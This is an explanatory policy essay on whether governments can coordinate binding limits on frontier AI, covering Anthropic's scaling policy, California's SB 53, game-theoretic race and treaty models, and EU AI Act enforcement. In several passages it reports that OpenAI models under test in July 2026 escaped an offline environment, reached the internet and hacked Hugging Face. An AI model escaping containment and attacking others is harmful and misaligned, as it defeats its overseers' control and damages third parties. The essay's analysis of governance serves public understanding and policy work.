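# Can Governments Coordinate Binding Limits on AI Development Despite Competition Between Them?

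## What would force AI developers to act, and who can impose it?

Binding limits on AI development are rules that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to test them, report on them or stop work on them. Companies that don't comply face a penalty or lose a market or a contract. The rules apply to frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips, a process called training, and then sell access to them around the world. Each company answers to the laws of the place where it is based, but its models have effects across borders. Any jurisdiction can write rules for developers, whether it is a country, part of a country such as California, or a bloc such as the European Union.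 Each also has reason to worry that strict rules at home will give the advantage to developers elsewhere.

### The four parts of a forcing function

People who work on AI policy often use the phrase "forcing function" for a rule or condition that makes a developer do something by a set date, or before a set step, or else face a stated consequence. The phrase is informal and has no legal definition. It becomes more useful once one splits it into four parts:

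- the duty, meaning what the developer has to do;
- the trigger that switches the duty on, which can be a date, a capability level or a product launch;
- the consequence for a developer that does not comply;
- the waiver, meaning who can suspend the duty, rewrite it or decline to enforce it.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models. Early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place by the time a model reached a specified capability level, such as enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Breaking that commitment would have damaged the company's reputation and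 perhaps drawn some attention from regulators.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally let the company waive its own restrictions in some cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, traces this exception through the policy's footnotes. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended the exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself to it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified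 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company already is.

Anthropic's reason for the change is worth considering because governments give much the same one. If one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful developers take the lead and the overall danger may not fall. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody would keep. They also report that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very burdensome duties. It was also hard to tell when a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not strongly claim that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took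 so long that more powerful models were released before the results came in.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, places legal duties on AI developers. A 2025 alert from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law firm ZwillGen summarises the definition of such an incident as model behaviour that causes, or materially risks, death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and risk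 assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the state's attorney general can enforce the act through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is binding because people outside the company control both the penalties and any exemption from them. The legislature can amend the law, and the attorney general can choose not to sue, but a developer such as OpenAI cannot waive or weaken the law's requirements as it could those of its own published policy.

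SB 53 mostly requires developers to report information, so it imposes no heavier a duty than Anthropic's old promise to stop. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could need $100 billion in capital, 100,000 times that amount. Before the law passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis that lists the late amendments.

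In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on a claim of public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Two days later California published recommendations for new legislation that would go beyond a duty to report, with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal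 oversight.

The same four parts are useful for assessing the newest American arrangement, the accord that the White House and six technology companies reached in September 2026. Dates were added after a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The accord therefore has duties and triggers, but because it is voluntary, a breach has no legal consequence and each company can waive its own duties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

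### Four kinds of body, four levers

If the law authorizes it, a regulator can directly fine a developer, order it to change or withdraw a product, or bar it from the market. The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive law of this kind. These powers are strong inside the regulator's territory, but they influence foreign companies only to the extent that those companies want to do business there.

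Treaty blocs constrain AI developers indirectly. A treaty creates duties between states, and each state must then pass or enforce laws that bind its own developers, so a treaty can fail at either step. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees a bargain in which states share the benefits of nuclear technology in return for a commitment not to turn it into weapons. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes a proposal for a similar AI agency and two obstacles to it. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas "AI" covers almost anything, and international organisations don't easily accommodate the private companies that dominate the field. Interest in the legal route has grown since AI executives began issuing public warnings. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton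 (2026) cite those warnings as grounds for urgent international legal work.

In November 2026 Canada, France and several other governments joined ten AI companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security, a joint declaration rather than a treaty. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had explained how these promises would be enforced. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a specialist in technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

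Governments can impose requirements on AI developers through procurement, without a treaty and often without a new statute. A ministry, an army or a health service can require testing, audits or incident reporting in a contract, then withhold payment or cancel if the supplier doesn't comply. These terms are legally binding, but only on companies that want the contract enough to accept them.

Standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical rules but cannot fine anyone. Their documents gain force when a law or a contract adopts them. The other bodies need this work because a duty to "test adequately" means little until somebody has defined an adequate test, and much of what such a regime would need to function does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP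 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) faults a framework proposed by OpenAI for going into far more detail on pre-emption (the displacement of state law by national law) than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments.

### Use, release and development

Pressure on AI developers can target a model's use, its release or its development.

Rules on use govern what people do with a finished model, for instance in a car, a bank or a medical device. The user is normally inside the jurisdiction, and the industry often already has a regulator. Rules on release govern whether and how a developer may put a model on the market. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a release rule in the form of a government testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. A country that builds no frontier models can still apply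 a release rule, because it controls access to its own market.

Rules on development apply earlier, to a model's training and to its testing and internal use before release. They are the hardest to coordinate, because training can happen outside the market that a government is trying to protect. If a country forbids training above a certain scale, a developer can train abroad and sell the model back. The country can then refuse entry to models whose developers ignored the limit. But it has no such leverage over a developer that never sells there, and a dangerous model can still reach its networks. The July attack on Hugging Face came from models under test, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late to stop it.

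Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the division by regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. SB 53 goes partway in this direction. It gives developers with revenue under $500 million lighter duties and requires large ones to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Regulating the whole company can cover its internal work, but some government still needs authority over the company. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that development rules can work. They argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

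Tshilidzi Marwala warns in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) that companies that find safety audits too burdensome may move development to places with fewer restrictions, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The concern is reasonable, but Marwala gives no example of an AI developer doing this. California offers weak evidence against it. In 2026, with its AI law SB 53 in force, the state drew $366 billion of AI-related venture capital, about 90 per cent of all venture capital in the country, according to an August report quoted by the Los Angeles Times. This shows that a light law did not deter investors, but it is little evidence of how developers would respond to a law that could stop a training run.

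### Why two countries matter most

California can sue over testing because OpenAI is in San Francisco. Few other governments are in that position. The companies that build frontier models are in the United States and China, as are most of the companies that supply their chips and computing power. The main exception is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to Chatham House, the two countries together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. Forecasts put Chinese investment at $98 billion for 2025, and reported private investment in the United States was $110 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same year or count exactly the same things. The European Union has few frontier companies and little chip manufacturing, and most developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology.

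So Washington and Beijing can reach development directly, and nearly everyone else must work through use, release or purchase. Unfortunately, as Just Security's essay observes, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. Whether governments can coordinate binding limits in spite of this is a matter on which people give four main answers:

- Competition defeats binding limits: Chatham House judges binding international coordination difficult, "if not impossible", under current conditions, and expects a durable system to emerge, if it does, only in response to a crisis.
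- A coalition can bind developers through market access: Marwala, writing for the United Nations University, wants governments to recognise one another's core safety standards and to admit only models that come with auditable records of training and testing.
- Only a bargain between the United States and China can work: this follows most naturally from Chatham House's picture of two dominant powers, although Chatham House does not itself draw the conclusion and considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present.
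- Binding limits are not desirable: the Cato Institute's Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, comes close to this view when he welcomes a voluntary path towards self-regulation as in many ways a positive step.

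## Why would governments hold back from limits that would benefit them all?

Most governments worry more about regulating AI too heavily than too lightly. Just Security attributes this largely to a fear that strict rules would drive innovation abroad, and considers this caution rational for smaller jurisdictions, which mostly follow rules that others write. If every government reasons this way, all may end up with weak limits even though each would prefer strict limits everywhere. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard descriptions of this kind of failure, and the right remedy depends on which one fits AI.

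### Penalties or assurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, two countries each choose whether to limit AI development or to race. Suppose that each gets 3 points if both limit and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other country does, each gets one point more by racing than by limiting, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had limited.

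The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them could catch a hare alone. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if just one number changes, so that a country that races alone gets 2 instead of 4. With AI, racing alone could be worth less because it still risks a catastrophe that would hit the racer too.

| A country's own payoff | If the other limits | If the other races |
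|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: limit | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: limit | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 2 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these numbers, a country should limit its AI development if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so trust doesn't solve the problem. A penalty larger than that gain, which is 1 point here, would solve it. In a stag hunt, neither country wants to race alone, so they can do without a penalty if they have assurance, meaning good grounds for each to believe that the other will hold back.

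Real agreements can face both problems at once. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* identifies both in climate policy. Some countries would like to free ride, benefiting from others' emissions cuts without making their own. Others might be willing to cut emissions, but only if they are assured that the rest will too.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI governance is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. It lists five conditions for such a dilemma: there are several independent actors, each actor's choice harms the others, racing is the better choice for each whatever the others do, all would be better off if all held back, and enforcement is difficult. It also ranks governing transformative AI as orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. That ranking deserves little weight,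 because this is a preliminary working paper and the index behind the ranking depends on Dasdan's judgment of how severe each condition is. The more important claim is that racing is the better choice whatever the others do. A government that expected racing alone to end in its own disaster would reject that claim. It would be in a stag hunt, where holding back is the best choice if the others hold back too.

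### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can fine a country for refusing to sign a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett wrote in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that the essential feature of these agreements is that no third party can enforce them. They therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to keep the agreement, given how the others would respond if it left.

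*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models this problem as a prisoner's dilemma among any number of identical countries. Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together what is best for them as a group, while the outsiders choose separately. Outsiders never restrain themselves, because a country acting alone always loses more from restraint than it gains. Members restrain themselves only if there are enough of them that each gains more from their combined restraint than it loses from its own.

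In Barrett's model, treaty membership also settles at this minimum. Any country that left at that point would end the treaty and lose its own benefits, so it stays. If membership is above the minimum, a country can leave and keep the benefits without contributing, because the others carry on. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick. The coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less also hurts the remaining members.

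### A worked example with ten countries

Suppose ten identical countries each choose whether to limit AI development. A country that limits it loses 3.5, for example through slower growth. Its restraint also lowers risk for all ten countries, itself included, which is worth 1 to each. Rivalry transfers 0.1 from each restrained country to each unrestrained one.

If k of the 10 governments are members, each member gets k in benefits, gives up 3.5, and loses 0.1 to each of the 10 − k outsiders, for a total of 1.1k − 4.5. Each outsider gets the same k plus 0.1 from each member, for a total of 1.1k. If no government shows restraint, each gets zero.

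With four members, each would lose 0.1 (4.4 − 4.5), so they would do better to abandon the treaty. With five, each gains 1, and none has a reason to leave, because the other four would then give up and the country that left would get zero. With six, each gets 2.1, but a member that leaves gets 5.5 because the other five carry on. The treaty is therefore stable at five members. The five outsiders get 5.5 each, far more than the members who provide the benefit. The ten countries' combined gain is only half of what it would be if they all joined and got 6.5 each.

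A country gets 3.4 more by staying out than by joining, no matter how many others have joined. If every outsider faces a penalty above 3.4, such as the trade restrictions some real treaties have used, each country does better by joining, and all ten join.

The table shows what happens as rivalry grows.

| Loss to each outsider | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Stable size | Penalty that makes joining pay |
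|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k − 3.5 | k | 4 | above 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1k − 4.5 | 1.1k | 5 | above 3.4 |
| 1 | 2k − 13.5 | 2k | 7 | above 11.5 |

Barrett's general formula gives the same sizes. If a member's payoff is dk − c, where k is the number of members, d is the gain from each additional member and c is the fixed cost, the stable size is the first whole number above c/d. In the middle row, 4.5 divided by 1.1 is about 4.1, so the stable size is five.

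Fiercer rivalry produces a larger coalition only because it raises the number of countries needed to start one. When the rivalry loss is 1, six members would lose 1.5 each, so a coalition needs at least seven. The seven members then get only 0.5 each, while the three outsiders get 14 each, so every country would rather be an outsider. The penalty needed to bring the outsiders in has more than tripled, even though universal restraint is still worth 6.5 to each country.

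### Where real countries differ from the example

The example assumes identical countries, though Barrett acknowledges that real ones are not. The assumption is especially inaccurate for AI, because the United States and China host most of the developers whose restraint would matter. Which countries join a treaty therefore matters more than how many do. Five small countries would not supply half of the benefit, even if they complied fully.

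The example also leaves out the harm that a real trade restriction does to the country imposing it. Each of the coalition's five members gains only 1 from the treaty, so if each lost more than 1 by penalising the outsiders, they would be better off with no treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility for this sort of reason, and may also lack legitimacy.

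Finally, the treaty holds together only if its members are willing to dissolve it when one of them leaves. In the example with five members, the remaining four lose 0.1 each by carrying on without the fifth. They might well accept such a small loss to avoid restarting dangerous projects or dismantling the agencies that oversee them. But if the fifth member expects them to do so, it can leave and get 4.4 instead of 1.

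Dealing with one another year after year may not be enough to make countries cooperate. In theory, a strategy called Grim can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players in a repeated game. Everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then nobody ever cooperates again. But Barrett argues that because governments talk to each other, they would all prefer to forgive a defector and start again, so no country should believe the threat of permanent punishment.

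Barrett therefore looks for a punishment that the other members would want to carry out. Under his candidate, called Getting-Even, the offender makes amends by cooperating for a while as the others stop restraining themselves. With ten countries and a rivalry loss of 0.1, each of the nine punishers would get 1.1 during the punishment but 6.5 if everyone resumed restraint instead, so they would not carry it out. Barrett's condition shows that at most five countries could sustain full cooperation with these payoffs, the same number as in the one-off version.

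His most discouraging result is that broad agreements tend to hold where they achieve the least. Suppose there is no rivalry, but holding back means giving up 9.5 instead of 3.5. A treaty with nine members would leave each of them 0.5 worse off, so members benefit only if all ten countries take part, and the treaty collapses if any one leaves. All ten therefore stay in, but each gains only 0.5. When countries give up little by holding back and the benefits are large, a few members can gain without the rest, which makes free riding attractive.

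Barrett also concludes that keeping countries in a treaty is harder than making members comply. The most the other members can do to punish a member that cheats is to stop cooperating, which is also how they respond to a country that leaves. A threat strong enough to keep a country in the treaty is therefore strong enough to make it comply. This assumes that every country can see what the others do, and AI training is much harder to observe than treaty membership.

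For the same reasons, the number of signatures is a poor measure of a treaty's success. According to Barrett (2008), a treaty succeeds only if countries join it, they comply with it, and it requires something substantial of them. Meeting one or two of these conditions is easy. Almost every country joined the United Nations climate convention and all of them complied, but it didn't require them to cut emissions.

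Governments could turn the problem into something closer to a stag hunt. *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett's slides on the climate agreement, describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and suggests using it for coordination. Treaties commonly include a clause that prevents them from binding anyone until a set number of countries have ratified them. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A government can then sign without fear of being the only one bound by the limits.

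Linking a treaty to trade can also help. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that in simple theory such a link can at best create a coordination game, in which countries still have to settle on the better outcome. Trade penalties can therefore make cooperation possible but not certain, and governments using them would still have to persuade one another that enough countries will take part.

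### How a race wears down safety

In Barrett's model, each country either holds back or doesn't. AI developers have more options, since they can test a system for a month, a week or not at all before releasing it. Race models are meant to represent this range of options by letting competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Teams also have a degree of enmity, ranging from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where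 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero if μ is larger than en. With μ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. So in this model, merging projects or reducing hostility would lower the risk even if nobody agreed on any safety rules.

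More surprisingly, information can increase the danger. With two teams and full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent whether teams learn only their own skill or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. If all the teams can see one another's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so with full enmity a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of 0.3, and a tie produces a safety level of zero.

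In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states that compete to deploy a powerful but dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. They are less pessimistic about information than Armstrong and his co-authors, showing that learning about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger or increase it. States compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners if they learn that they are close.

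In these models, the harm comes from information about how capable a rival is, not from transparency in general. Governments in a stag hunt need to know whether their rivals are keeping their promises. A good inspection system would therefore reveal a lot about compliance and as little as possible about how advanced a country's AI is.

### When would two powers keep an agreement?

The model that comes closest to a bargain between the United States and China is in a study of AI chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying or enforcing rules on their use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, ask whether either of two powers would gain by secretly breaking an agreement to limit AI. They give the value of keeping it as 1. They then multiply three numbers to find the value of breaking it:

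- how much a state values winning the AI race, compared with keeping the agreement;
- the probability that an unrestricted race does not end in catastrophe;
- the probability that the state which breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing the race counts as zero, the same as a catastrophe. If the product is below 1, neither side wants to cheat as long as the other complies, so the two powers are in a stag hunt. If it's above 1, each side gains by cheating, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

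As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives a side more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep that chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other side would respond at once.

The result is sensitive to how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2 and the risk is still 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, which leaves very little margin. Raising the risk of catastrophe to one in three brings the threshold back up to 75 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is only a reasonable guess, loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher number because they were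 interested in a world without coordination.

Researchers disagree over which game AI competition resembles, and the answer depends on how dangerous governments believe AI is, how much they think the winner would gain, and how they rate their own chances. These beliefs can change even if the technology does not. Two governments could also see the same situation differently, with one worried mainly about catastrophe and the other about losing.

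A country that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get by joining. Aarne and Petrie say that such a leader might still join under plausible assumptions, but with the prize at 1.5, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed about 17 per cent. Otherwise the country behind would have to offer concessions. It has good reason to, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it.

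*The IAEA Solution*, a race model published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests a different trade, in which the leading country would share some of its technical knowledge and the country behind would stay out of one particular technology in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is within certain ranges.

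Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model probably understates the temptation to cheat. Most states would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, but the model assigns both outcomes a value of zero. Correcting this would raise the value of racing, particularly for governments that consider a catastrophe unlikely.

### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a real example of restraint that depends on competition. Its third version weakened the company's promise to pause, so that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

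This is very close to how the leading team behaves in *Racing to the Precipice* when everyone's skill is visible. A company can stop for a few months and still be ahead only if it starts far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, because nobody had promised to match its pause, and in the ten-country example a country that holds back alone ends up 3.4 worse off while the others gain only 1.1 each.

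A policy of pausing only when significantly ahead would lead no developer to pause in a close race, which is when the models predict developers will be least cautious. Even if every developer adopted the policy, at most one could be significantly ahead at any time, so at most one would pause. If companies instead promised to pause when named rivals also pause, with some means of checking, they could all meet the condition at once.

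Governments face the same choice between conditions. The United States could promise to limit its developers for as long as it is comfortably ahead of China, or for as long as China limits its own. The first promise gives China a reason to catch up, and only the second gives it a reason to hold back. Anthropic's policy is weak evidence of what a government would do, and the company has said that it remains free to pause whenever it wants. But the policy does show how a developer that took the risks seriously enough to bind itself publicly reconsidered once it was clear that others had not followed.

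### Perhaps restraint is not a shared good

All of these models assume that one country's restraint is good for the others. The ten-country example assumes that each restrained country gives everyone a benefit of 1. If that benefit were below 0.35, universal restraint would leave all ten countries worse off than no restraint, so they would be better off if competition prevented it.

There is a good case that the benefit could be this low, or that nobody can tell. Limits delay useful systems along with dangerous ones, and a delay in the countries that build the best models hurts everyone who would have used them. Just Security recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described half a century ago. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but people don't know enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time they know, controlling it has become slow and expensive.

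If governments know this little, variety is valuable. They have at least four kinds of AI rules to choose from, according to Just Security: existing data protection law, specific fixes for particular sectors, a single comprehensive act like the European Union's, and controls on hardware. Nobody has shown which works best. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised federalism because a single state could serve as a laboratory for new policies. A global rule would end such experiments, and if it turned out to be bad, there would be no country without it to show the harm it had done.

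California published recommendations for a stronger law only months after the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in its first one. Amending a treaty would have taken much longer.

Some of the race models also support the objection. Armstrong and his co-authors found that more competitors can make a race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, their formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team skilled enough to win without taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another GovAI model, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Restraint by the leading country could therefore backfire if it let the other catch up.

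The argument's weak point is Brandeis's own condition that a state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Rules on how people use AI roughly meet that condition. If one country lets AI systems give medical advice and its neighbour does not, each mostly lives with its own results, and both can learn from the comparison. But developing systems that can escape a test environment and attack computers elsewhere, as OpenAI's did in July, does not meet it, because this can endanger people in countries that chose to forbid such development.

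Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because by the time a harm is obvious enough to settle the argument, it may be too late to control the technology easily. And in the model of the race, adding competitors can reduce the danger only if teams don't know how skilled their rivals are. When everyone's skill is public, adding teams always increases the danger. AI companies publish test results for their AI systems, so they know a good deal about one another.

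The objection is therefore a good reason to keep binding limits narrow. Governments could agree on a common minimum for training and testing the most capable models, where the risks cross borders, and continue to compete over almost everything else. They could also set the minimum to expire unless they renew it, so that a mistake would not be permanent. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero should reject even this minimum, and Aarne and Petrie accept that governments may not need to coordinate at all if the risk is very low.

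## What has happened to the European Union for binding first?

In the ten-country example, a government that limits AI development alone ends up worse off. The nearest real case is the European Union, which passed a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, when the United States had no national equivalent. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since, according to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm.

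The EU differs from the countries in the example because it has few frontier developers to hold back. The best known is Mistral, in France. Most other frontier developers are American, and EU law reaches them because they want to sell in Europe. If going first hurts Europeans, much of the harm would therefore come from products that launch late or never, and from investment that goes elsewhere.

### What developers have to do

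The AI Act has one set of rules for finished AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and another for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and on which companies build such systems. The rules for models matter most for frontier AI. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, companies that provide these models have four basic duties:

- to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request;
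- to tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers who release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk".

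Providers of those advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Nemko Digital, a certification firm, says providers must also evaluate the models, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure. Part of the law applies before release, because providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

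A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. A company that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, at least until a harmonised European standard exists. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) points out that signatories can also expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than other companies.

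### The enforcement ladder

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only discuss them with companies informally. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the act set out five enforcement steps.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | At any time, if it states its legal basis and purpose |
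| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through independent experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | Where necessary; a measure to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Market removal (Article 93) | Restrict sales of the model, or have the provider withdraw or recall it | Where necessary |
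| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to respond |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the Commission demand a model's source code and weights when evaluating it, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logging where that is necessary to keep the test confidential.

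The Commission doesn't have to take the steps in order. It can fine a company as soon as the company gives a misleading answer to an information request. In an urgent case, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has found initial evidence of a breach. An ordinary fine takes longer because the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

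Christoph calculates that the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, far above the ceiling in California's SB 53. The official text of Article 101 applies the same 3 per cent ceiling to companies that ignore an information request, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1 per cent for them.

As with SB 53, public authorities control the waiver, because the Commission may use each of these powers but never has to. Its clearest powers concern the release of models. It can keep a model out of Europe, but none of the five steps expressly allows it to stop a training run in another country.

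### The first four months

The Commission almost certainly first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week. Euractiv's report rules out the later dates given by a legal commentary on Mondaq (29 August) and by Stan (2026) in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (1 September).

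The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission sent another set, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

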